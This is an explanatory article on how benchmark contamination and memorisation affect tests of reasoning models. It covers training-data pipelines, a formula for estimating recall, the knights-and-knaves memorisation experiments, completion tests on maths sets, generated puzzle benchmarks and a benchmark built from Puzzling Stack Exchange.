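# Testing reasoning models with newly written puzzles that have no published solutions

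## Recall, reasoning and what an unpublished solution can show

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks consist of puzzles, such as riddles, logic grids, competition mathematics and programming exercises. Puzzles suit this purpose because most need little specialist knowledge and have answers that are easy to check.

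Many published puzzles are on the web, often with their solutions, and models get much of their training text from the web. A model that solves such a puzzle may have worked out the answer, or it may be relying on recall, which means producing the answer, or the steps to it, because they were in its training data. Recall is made possible by contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. Puzzles with no published solutions offer one way to separate recall from reasoning, though a less complete one than it may seem.

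### From web page to training data

Few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its model Olmo 3, and the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how the developers processed web text. They began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages in bulk, and extracted the text of each page, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult content, garbled text and languages other than English cut the number to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the pages by topic and quality, drew more heavily on the better ones, and trained the model on about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages supplied 76% of these tokens, and most of the rest came from academic documents and program code.

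A tidy page of riddles in English would pass filters like these. Deduplication reduces the number of copies of a popular riddle but keeps at least one, and a later step that favors good pages may bring back some of the repetition.

Puzzles can also enter the training data more directly, through post-training, when developers follow pretraining with smaller collections of questions and answers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's post-training data and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in a test of logic-grid puzzles. Olmo's developers had reported a score on the same test, and have since corrected the error.

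A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, no training data was collected. A puzzle first published after that date is a post-cutoff puzzle for that model. Different parts of the training data can end at different dates. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, but its Wikipedia text runs only to March 2023. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested reported cutoffs by collecting monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles and measuring which month's text each model predicted best. The RedPajama models, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best predicted the 2019 versions, because recent web snapshots contain much old text. This error is fairly harmless for a tester, since it means the model's knowledge is older than the reported date suggests. The model's release date is an even safer boundary.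 *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on problems from new mathematics competitions, puts a warning sign beside every model released after the competition.

### What can leak

Consider a puzzle with a short answer. A snail at the bottom of a 10-metre well climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 metres each night. On which day does it get out? The tempting answer is the tenth. The right one is the eighth, because after seven days and nights the snail is at 7 metres and the next climb takes it to the top. Any of the following could be in a model's training data:

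- The question alone, as on a site that posts problems without solutions. This makes the wording familiar and settles nothing. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term input contamination for this case, and input-and-label contamination for a question that appears together with its answer.
- The answer, "the eighth day", next to the question. A model can repeat it without any idea of why it is right.
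- A worked solution, with the seven days and the final climb. A model that reproduces it will appear to reason, since the steps are there on the page. Removing the original question from the data does not remove everything of this sort: *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, solution fragments, records of discussions and synthetic data among the things that may remain.
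- A near-copy, which is an older problem, already published, with the same solution or the same key step as a supposedly new one. If somebody wrote the snail puzzle today, an old puzzle about a frog in a 30-foot well would be a near-copy of it.
- The general method. Here that is the habit of treating the last step separately from the average progress, which a model could pick up from problems about fence posts or loan payments.

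Near-copies are the hardest of these to keep out. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for them, under the name "semantic duplicates", in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Every problem in a test of basic Python programming had at least one, as did 76% of the problems in a harder test of competitive programming. Developers' usual filters look for shared strings of words or characters, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-copies. Human authors also produce near-copies unintentionally. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and found 8 already online in a similar form. These were mostly easier problems, and they hardly affected the overall results.

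### What a correct answer shows

If a puzzle and its answer are both on the web, a model can answer correctly by reasoning or by remembering, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which it did. A wrong answer is more informative, but leaderboards rank models by their correct answers.

Models can recall test material on a large scale. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which are models straight from pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out further questions from the same test, along with their reference answers (the answers used for marking), none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base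 reproduced 9%. The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

That correction is deliberately harsh, since a model that can recite an exercise might also be able to solve it. As Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale*, even a word-for-word reply does not show which ability produced the correct answer. To measure how exposure affects scores, Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and a correct choice that no one could deduce from the task. He then trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so that every task could be tested with and without exposure. Without exposure, the models scored 25%, which is chance. Exposure added between 3 and 11 percentage points, even though the training data repeated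 every answer many times, so a model that has seen an answer can't necessarily produce it.

Studies disagree on how well recall survives rewording. Singh's effect persisted when he paraphrased the tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test with its solutions. Up to about ten copies made little difference, while around a hundred raised scores to the ceiling. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Their models were far smaller than Singh's and had to reproduce whole solutions, whereas Singh's only had to pick the right option. Either difference could explain the disagreement, but whatever the reason, rewording does not reliably remove the effects of contamination.

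If nobody had put a puzzle's solution into any text before the model's training ended, the model cannhave recalled that solution. It could still have guessed correctly, particularly if the answer is yes or no or a small number. It could also have recalled the solution to a nearly identical puzzle, or used a method that was common in its training data.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million documents from the training data of two models had raised or lowered the likelihood of a given reply. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For simple mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it occurred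 elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a procedure, such as a formula or code for the slope of a line. The study covered only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, in models that are now old, but it shows that a model can learn how to solve a problem from texts that do not contain the solution.

Researchers disagree about whether learning a method from similar problems should count against a model. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, a system that generates new problems by program, regard learning general strategies this way as what a test should measure. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on questions from the same distribution as the test as a form of contamination. The first view has considerable merit, since people also learn methods through practice, as chess players do with endgames, and nobody considers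 that cheating. But a practised method can be very narrow. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark of reasoning about short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, but stayed flat on a related test of detective puzzles. The detective puzzles are a weak comparison, because the model did little better than guess on them before training. Still, the skill it learned seems to have been of little use elsewhere, and unpublished solutions would not have exposed this, because the unseen questions were already new to the model.

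### Estimating how much is recall

A simple model turns the comparison of old and new puzzles into a number. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on old, published puzzles, *m* the share of them that it answers by recall, and *r* its accuracy when it must work the answer out. If recalled answers are always right, then

a = m + (1 − m)r, and therefore m = (a − r) / (1 − r).

The tester measures *a* on the old puzzles and uses the score on new ones to estimate *r*. If a model gets 80% on the old set and 60% on the new, and the two sets are equally hard, then m = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, meaning the model answered half of the old puzzles from memory. If the old set is easier, and the model could have solved 70% of it unaided, then m = 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. If the old set is easier still, with *r* at 80%, then the model recalled nothing and the gap between the two scores comes entirely from the difference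 in difficulty.

| Accuracy on the old set without recall (r) | Share recalled (m) | Points that recall adds to the score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 20 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 10 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

The last column is smaller than the middle one because the model could have solved some of the recalled puzzles anyway. In the first row, it recalls 50 of the 100 puzzles, 30 of which it would have solved without recall. Marking all 50 as wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does, would give it a score of 30%, when its true ability on these puzzles is 60%.

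So new questions prove little unless they are as hard as the old ones, and it is easy to change a question's difficulty by accident. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions. On one test, which asks for the right ending to a passage, uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Models contaminated on purpose showed no larger a gap. The paraphrasing had made the wrong endings harder to rule out for every model. Putting this gap into the formula would give an *m* of at least 0.21 where the true value is zero. Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting the gap that an uncontaminated model shows.

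Another remedy is to use human scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME by the scores that a given fraction of human contestants reached each year. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and one did about 40% better. The discrepancy was much smaller on a less prominent competition. This is considerably better evidence of contamination than a raw drop in scores from one year to the next, though it assumes that difficulty for models rises in proportion to difficulty for teenagers.

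Xiao and Cheng tried to avoid the problem by keeping the test fixed and comparing existing results from models with training cutoffs before and after it appeared, but they could not make this work. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on a test and are also more capable, and for 9 of the 11 benchmarks in one collection, no model was old enough to serve as a clean comparison.

The formula also assumes that the recalled puzzles are a fair sample of the old set, which they probably are not. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that easy questions tend to be short and formulaic and are more likely to recur online. Suppose the old and new sets are equally hard on average, but the model recalls the easier half of the old set and can work out only 50% of the harder half. It then scores 75% on the old set and 60% on the new, and the formula gives 0.375 instead of the true 0.5. Small samples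 also add error. With 100 new puzzles and a score of 60%, the usual 95% margin is about 10 points either way, which alone can move *m* from 0.34 to 0.60.

Equal scores on old and new puzzles do not prove that a model is uncontaminated, at least when a language model helped word the puzzles. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to rephrase a set of questions on which models were known to do worse after their training cutoff. The solutions stayed the same, but the decline disappeared.

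### New to which model, and when

Testers can obtain new puzzles in several ways. They can wait and use questions that appeared after the model's cutoff, such as those from each year's competitions. They can alter the numbers or a few words in a known puzzle so that the published answer no longer fits. They can disguise a puzzle by rewriting its surface details while keeping the problem and answer the same, hoping that the model will not recognise it. They can use a program to generate more instances than any training set could hold; the system that Srivastava and colleagues built can generate over 10^15 for each kind of task. People can also write new questions from scratch, but this is slow and expensive, and they may still produce a near-copy of an existing puzzle.

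Generated puzzles are the clearest example of partial novelty. A newly generated Sudoku grid has no published solution, but the game itself is not new, and developers use the same kind of program to make training material. *SynLogic* (2025), for example, offers 35 kinds of generated logic task for that purpose, including Sudoku and ciphers.

Whether a puzzle is new depends on the model and the date. A puzzle published in September 2025 is new to a model whose training data ends in June 2025, but may not be new to that model's successor six months later. Keeping the puzzle offline only delays this, and Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) think it unrealistic to expect unpublished problems to stay out of reach (*Putnam-AXIOM*). A puzzle can also stop being new to a model without further training if someone connects the model to a search engine. The MathArena project now also draws questions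 from recent research papers. Because those papers are public, it runs models on these questions without web search or any other tools (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

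## Knights and knaves: what memorising puzzles does to a model

Testers usually have to guess what a model's training data contained. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by training two models on a known set of logic puzzles. They then tested the models on the same puzzles, on slightly changed versions and on new ones. The models are now old, but the experiment still shows unusually clearly what happens when a model memorises puzzles.

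### How the puzzles work

The puzzles are set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Each inhabitant makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are the same type". Two people can have four combinations of types, and a combination fits only if every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false.

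| A | B | A's statement | B's statement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No: A would be a knight who lies |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No: B would be a knight who lies |
| Knave | Knave | True | True | No: both would be knaves who tell the truth |

So A is a knight and B is a knave. Changing "the same type" to "different types" reverses the truth of B's statement in every row and leaves A's alone. The original answer no longer works, because B would be a knave who tells the truth. The new answer is that A is a knave and B is a knight. A model that has memorised the original answer will get both people wrong, even though checking the cases takes no more work than before.

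A program can produce such puzzles without limit. The generator that Xie and colleagues wrote builds each statement at random from simple claims, such as "Zoey is lying", which it joins with *and*, *or*, *not*, *if* and *if and only if*. Write Bᵢ for "person i is a knight" and Sᵢ for "person i's statement is true". A solution is then any choice of knights and knaves that makes the following formula true:

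(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

The program tries all 2ⁿ combinations, keeps the puzzle only if exactly one of them works, and then turns it into English with randomly chosen names. For eight people there are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles, and roughly 30% of them have a single solution. There are so few two-person puzzles that the researchers could use only 200 for training.

The program also makes small changes to existing puzzles. It replaces one person's whole statement or a single claim within it, as in the example above, and keeps the new puzzle only if it has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original one. Other changes affect only the wording or the order of the statements. For example, the program may use rarer names or replace "knight" and "knave" with "hero" and "villain".

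### A score for memorisation

A student who has learned the answers to a practice exam by heart will do well on the same questions and badly if the teacher alters them slightly. Xie and colleagues built their memorisation score on this idea. For a model *f* and a set of puzzles *D*, Acc(*f*; *D*) is the share of puzzles that the model solves. The consistency ratio, CR(*f*; *D*), is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. The score, which they call LiMem, is

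LiMem(f; D) = Acc(f; D) × (1 − CR(f; D)).

The memorisation score is the number of puzzles that the model solves only in their original form, divided by the total number of puzzles. If a model solves 90 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after they are changed, its consistency ratio is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves hardly any puzzles, so readers also need to check its accuracy.

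A model that has not memorised the puzzles can also score above zero. Suppose it reasons erratically and solves any puzzle, original or changed, with probability *p*. Then the probability that it solves the original and misses the changed version is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and less otherwise. A score of 0.2 could therefore result from unreliable reasoning alone. Unreliability is a less likely explanation for scores well above 0.25, provided the changed puzzles are no harder than the originals.

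### What the training did

The puzzles were difficult for most models of the time before any special training. Apart from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, none of the 17 models tested solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones. o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini solved 63% of the puzzles with two people, 42% with three and 1% with eight.

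The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, meaning they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. They trained a separate copy for each number of people in a puzzle, in most cases on 1,000 puzzles. Training ran through the puzzles up to 50 times for Llama and 5 times for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained some copies on only the questions and answers, and others also on worked steps that the program had written.

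The models did very well on the three- and five-person puzzles they had seen in training, and GPT-4o-mini solved nearly 100% of them. Small changes to the logic made the models fail on many of the puzzles they had solved. On the eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation score was about 0.5, meaning that for about half of the puzzles, the models solved the original but failed on the changed version. That is twice the maximum score for an erratic reasoner. Among the five- and eight-person puzzles the models solved, they were more likely to solve the changed version if they had not seen the original in training, which also suggests memorisation. With three people, there was little difference.

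Changing a puzzle's wording lowered accuracy less than changing its logic, so the models had not simply memorised the text. The exception was a version in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, which cut accuracy almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the new rule. If so, this drop reflects the models' associations with the word "knight" more than their memory of specific puzzles.

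Surprisingly, the training that led the models to memorise puzzles also made them better at puzzles they had not seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from about 1%. Guessing would solve only one in 256, so luck cannot explain that result. After the same kind of training, Llama solved 87% of new three-person puzzles, up from nearly zero. Llama's starting score was below the one in eight that guessing would solve, so some of its gain probably came from learning how to lay out an answer, but that leaves most of the gain unexplained.

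Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. But one copy of GPT-4o-mini, trained on worked solutions to eight-person puzzles, sometimes got stuck on two-person ones, repeatedly listing assumptions without reaching a conclusion. It had evidently learned more than a list of answers, but not a method that works for any number of people.

As training went on, the models' memorisation scores rose, while the share of their solutions that failed after a change to the puzzle fell. Both can happen because the score is the model's accuracy multiplied by that share. A hypothetical model that solves 30% of its training puzzles, and fails 80% of those after a change, scores 0.24. If it later solves all of them and fails half after a change, it scores 0.5. It has then memorised more answers, but a larger share of its solutions also hold up when the puzzles change.

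For further evidence, Xie and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to Llama's internal activity to see whether that activity distinguished true conclusions about a puzzle from false ones. After Llama was trained on answers alone, the classifier's accuracy was almost perfect around the 14th and 15th layers, whereas on the original model it was usually below 90%. They measured accuracy on the same conclusions they had used to fit the classifier, which inflates both figures, so the difference between the models is better evidence than the near-perfect score.

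They also trained models on wrong answers, with less clear results. Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong. The researchers point out that a wrong answer could still have some roles right, and that the model might have learned from those. But they swapped a random number of roles in each answer, from one to all of them, so on average more than half were wrong. Their explanation seems incomplete, and learning the answer format may again have contributed. GPT-4o-mini improved when half or fewer of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

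The conference version of the study, by Xie and colleagues (2025), adds zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with things such as houses and pets. The result was again heavy memorisation together with better performance on new puzzles.

### Memory and reasoning in one model

Training on the same puzzles taught the model both to recall answers and to reason, so evidence of one ability is not evidence against the other. The simple formula for estimating recall assumes that the model either remembered each answer or worked it out. That may be a tolerable simplification for a single answer, but it does not describe the model as a whole. Proof that a model has memorised a benchmark is a good reason to distrust its score there, but it does not show that the model would fail on new questions.

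It is also hard to tell which puzzles a model has memorised. Xie and colleagues labelled each solved training puzzle by whether the model could still solve it after the puzzle was changed. They then tried to predict the label from the text of the puzzle, the worked steps and the model's response. Their best predictors scored between 0.63 and 0.79, depending on the model and its training, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these features are somewhat informative but don't give a clear rule.

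Later work also treats memorisation and reasoning as connected. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how models memorise wrong answers in their training data, and concluded that this memorisation builds on the models' reasoning mechanisms rather than replacing them. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) places memorisation at one end of what it calls pattern-based reasoning, where the model has met the same problem before. Further along are problems that share a story or structure with a familiar one. This fits the knights and knaves results well, since changing the names in a puzzle hurt performance only a little, while changing its logic hurt it more.

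How much a model memorises also depends on how developers train it. *Logic-RL* (2025) used the LiMem score to compare two training methods on the same kind of puzzle. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions, raised accuracy on unseen puzzles slightly, while the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers as it tries problems, raised accuracy much more, with little or no increase in memorisation. Reinforcement learning is a standard part of training for reasoning models, so they may memorise less heavily than the models in the 2024 experiment did.

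### Finishing a question from memory

Xie and colleagues could measure memorisation because they controlled the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a completion test for a benchmark that is already on the web. They gave a model the opening of a question and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. They also checked whether the model's output contained the right answer, even though it had not seen the whole question.

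One prompt contained only the start of a problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed it exactly as in the original, which asks for how many of these n the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The number 2²⁴ can't be worked out mathematically from the opening words. Given the same words, Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

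The table gives results for a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and includes the wording completed by Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. For the first three columns of figures, the models received only the first 60% of each question.

| Question set | Qwen: rest of wording exact | Llama: rest of wording exact | Qwen: correct answer from 60% | Qwen: correct answer from full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
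| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen2.5 could complete many questions from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, which all predate it, but none from the two 2025 sets, which appeared after its release. On AIME 2024, it answered 4 of 30 questions correctly whether it saw each question in full or only 40% of it. MinervaMath is also an older set, but the model could complete almost none of it, so a question's age alone does not show that a model has memorised it.

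These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the older questions. The comparison with Llama is more useful for judging how well the models completed the wording than how well they answered the questions, because under these settings Llama solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 even with the full questions. The length of the missing part also matters. When the researchers showed 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen completed 17% of the questions exactly and Llama 10%, although both models were older than the competition, probably because the endings of such questions are formulaic enough to guess.

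Failure to complete a question is much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3 models. Given 60% of each question, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the questions in MATH-500, while the post-trained version completed 7.4%. Post-training must have changed how the model continues a text, but there is no reason to think it erased the effects of earlier exposure to the questions. A tester with access only to the post-trained model could easily conclude that it had seen almost none of them.

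The completion test was part of an attempt to explain why, as other researchers had found, Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training merely made it easier for the model to produce answers it had memorised. To check, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, all newer than the model, and repeated the training on expressions of 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards ruined the model's performance.

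This supports their explanation but does not prove it, since long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Their answers are often long decimals, which models almost never get exactly right, and the researchers had to give partial credit for close answers to make the training work. Generated competition-style problems would have been a closer match, but they are far harder to produce.

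### New instances of a familiar type

Srivastava and colleagues apply the same approach on a much larger scale in BeyondBench, which generates 44 kinds of task, from sorting numbers to Sudoku and logic grids. They used it to test 101 models. A solver checks each constraint puzzle and lists every valid solution, so the model gets credit for any of them. The researchers assume that no training set holds more than 10¹² puzzles. Because each kind of task has at least 10¹⁵ possible puzzles, they put the chance that a given test puzzle is in the training data below one in a thousand. They claim protection only against memorised puzzles, not against learned methods.

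Even the narrower claim needs some care, because many of the possible puzzles are essentially the same. Swapping the digits in one Sudoku grid gives 9! = 362,880 versions that all require the same deductions. The developers also used a single random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, and published their code. That lets others repeat the experiment but also lets anyone regenerate the test puzzles, so later testers should choose a new seed and keep it private until they have finished.

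Generated puzzles are particularly good for measuring how performance changes with puzzle size, because the puzzles can grow while the rules stay the same. In BeyondBench, models that solved 80 to 90% of 4×4 Sudoku grids solved fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, most openly available models succeeded with three to five disks but failed with six or more. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a sixth disk raises the number of moves from 31 to 63. These models could evidently apply the rules, but not reliably over a long solution. The results date from 2025, so they are not a guide to what current models can do.

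Generated knights and knaves puzzles cannot show how a model handles a kind of problem it has never practised, because they have become a standard exercise. For example, *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses two-person puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a public collection of puzzle generators made for reinforcement learning. A model cannot recall the answer to a new puzzle, but it may still succeed because of long practice with the type. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) therefore overstates what the puzzles can do when it says they allow researchers to separate reasoning clearly from memorisation.

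Newer generators cover more kinds of tasks but still have this limit. *ArgGYM* (2026) tests reasoning about arguments that other arguments can defeat. It gives 18 models the same fixed set of 1,440 generated problems. This is sensible because a fixed set makes scores comparable, and the generator can replace it if it leaks.

Generators also make it easier to translate a puzzle into logic than it would be in ordinary life. They usually start with a logical formula and turn it into sentences, so, as *HyperLogic* (2026) points out, the formal version of the problem exists before the text does. A solver only has to reverse a fairly regular translation. *HyperLogic* instead asked undergraduates to write puzzles in Chinese, used AI agents to make them harder, and only then had two agents independently translate each puzzle into a program that computes the answer. Seven leading models solved between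 44.6% and 77.6% of the resulting puzzles. People can also supply other kinds of variety, such as the hand-made grids in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) or the riddles with the trick removed in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). But writing puzzles by hand takes a lot of work, and *HyperLogic*'s main set has 195 puzzles, fewer than a generator can produce in moments.

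## Puzzle websites: Puzzling Stack Exchange, Braingle and the NPR Sunday Puzzle

Writing puzzles by hand is slow, but hobbyists have been doing it for years and posting the results online. Puzzling Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for puzzle enthusiasts, holds more than 30,000 questions. Braingle collects brain teasers, which its users rate for difficulty. The American radio network NPR sets its listeners a new Sunday Puzzle every week and publishes transcripts of the programme. Benchmark makers can gather a lot of material from these sites with little effort. The puzzles come from many authors, so they vary more than a generator's output, and people have usually checked the answers by solving the puzzles themselves.

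These sites are risky sources of test puzzles because the answers are public too. A crawler that saves a puzzle from one of the three will usually save the answer with it, whereas authors on a few other sites, such as puzz.link, rarely post solutions. Stack Exchange also lets anyone republish its posts and releases the site's contents as a download every quarter, and benchmark makers add more copies when they publish their datasets. A model that can search the web can look up an answer during the test even if the answer was not in its training data.

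### Turning a hobby site into a benchmark

Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, built a benchmark of 23,777 puzzles from the Puzzling Stack Exchange archive, which runs from May 2014 to June 2026. People who post puzzles there almost always know the answer already, so accepting a reply confirms that it is right, whereas on most Stack Exchange sites it marks the reply the asker found most helpful. The researchers started with 30,526 questions and dropped 2,694 that moderators had closed, 4,054 with no accepted answer and one whose accepted answer was missing from the archive. One of them, who knows the site well, estimates that about 99% of the accepted answers are correct. About 5% of the puzzles have another valid answer, for which a model gets no credit.

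The main comparison uses 255 puzzles that have short answers and no images. The researchers drew 200 of them at random and added all 56 suitable puzzles posted on or after 1 May 2026, one of which was already in the random sample. They ran nine models on this set without tools, so none could search the web.

Each model had to end its reply with a line containing only its answer. A program compared that line with the reference answer, ignoring differences such as capital letters and punctuation and treating "forty-two" as equal to "42". If the two did not match, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether they meant the same thing. It was given the puzzle, the reference answer and the full accepted reply, with instructions not to solve the puzzle, to ignore the quality of the reasoning and to reject any reply that hedged between several answers.

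The scores depend heavily on this judge, because exact matching caught only 45 to 60% of the answers that eventually counted as correct. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the marking with two other judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No model's score changed by more than 1.6 points, and no judge noticeably favoured models from its own developer.

Extracting the reference answers caused more trouble. People on the site hide solutions in spoiler blocks, which readers click to reveal. The researchers first used the opening block of each accepted reply as the reference answer, but in about a tenth of the replies with several blocks, that block held only a step in the reasoning. In one reply, it named only the type of cipher, and the solution, "TRON", came three blocks later. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the answers and checked 50 of them by hand. They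 found 46 correct, fixed two and could not verify the other two. With the better references, the strongest models scored up to 2.8 points lower, because the judge had been accepting incomplete answers to puzzles with several parts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came first with 74.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%. Some of the smaller differences between models are hard to interpret, partly because the older Claude models had no limit on how long they could reason, while most of the newer models ran at medium effort. Sharma and colleagues also left out puzzles on which a model failed to reply within ten minutes, and these tended to be the hardest for that model. When they recovered some of the missing replies by running the models again, the score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 55.0% to 50.6%.

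### Signs of recall in individual puzzles

All nine models solved the riddle "What is the beginning of eternity", whose answer is the letter E. Versions of this riddle are much older than the site, so the models could have been trained on it from many other sources. A puzzle may therefore be older than its posting date.

None of the models solved a riddle that begins "I'm gone before you know it", whose accepted answer is "pi/pie". GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both answered "time", which many people would consider just as good. "Pi/pie" is hard to reach by reasoning, so a model that gave this answer would probably be recalling it. The answer had been public for years, so the models' failure to give it suggests that they have not memorized the whole site.

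Sharma and colleagues also tested for recall by removing the pictures from 100 puzzles that include them, much as other researchers have cut off the ends of questions to see whether a model can fill them in. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 64.5% to 28.1%, and Opus 5.5's fell from 54.5% to 31.6%. The models could have recalled the remaining answers, or some puzzles could be solvable from the text alone. Recall should lead to higher scores on older puzzles, but without the pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 25.5% of the puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of those posted after its training cutoff. Only 20 of the puzzles were that new, so this evidence is modest, but the method is good because it looks for answers that a model should not be able to work out.

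### Old puzzles against new ones

Of the 255 text puzzles, 163 are from 2020 or earlier, 36 are from 2021 to April 2026, and 56 were posted in May 2026 or later. The table compares the oldest and newest groups.

| Model | All 255 puzzles | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Drop in points | New puzzles postdate the training cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 | Yes |
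| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 | No, they overlap |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.9% | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 60.7% | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 51.1% | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 | No, they overlap |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 | No, they overlap |
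| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 | Yes |

Every model scored 6 to 24 points lower on the new puzzles. Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. The models may have been trained on some of the older puzzles, which would have raised their scores on those, especially for the weaker models. Or recent puzzles may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more.

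The developers of three models give June 2026 as the training cutoff, so these models may have trained on some of the puzzles in the newest group. If recall caused the drops, these models' scores should have dropped less than those of the other six. They dropped more, by an average of about 15 points compared with 11. This is only slight evidence against recall, because a June cutoff does not mean that the training data included many pages from May and June.

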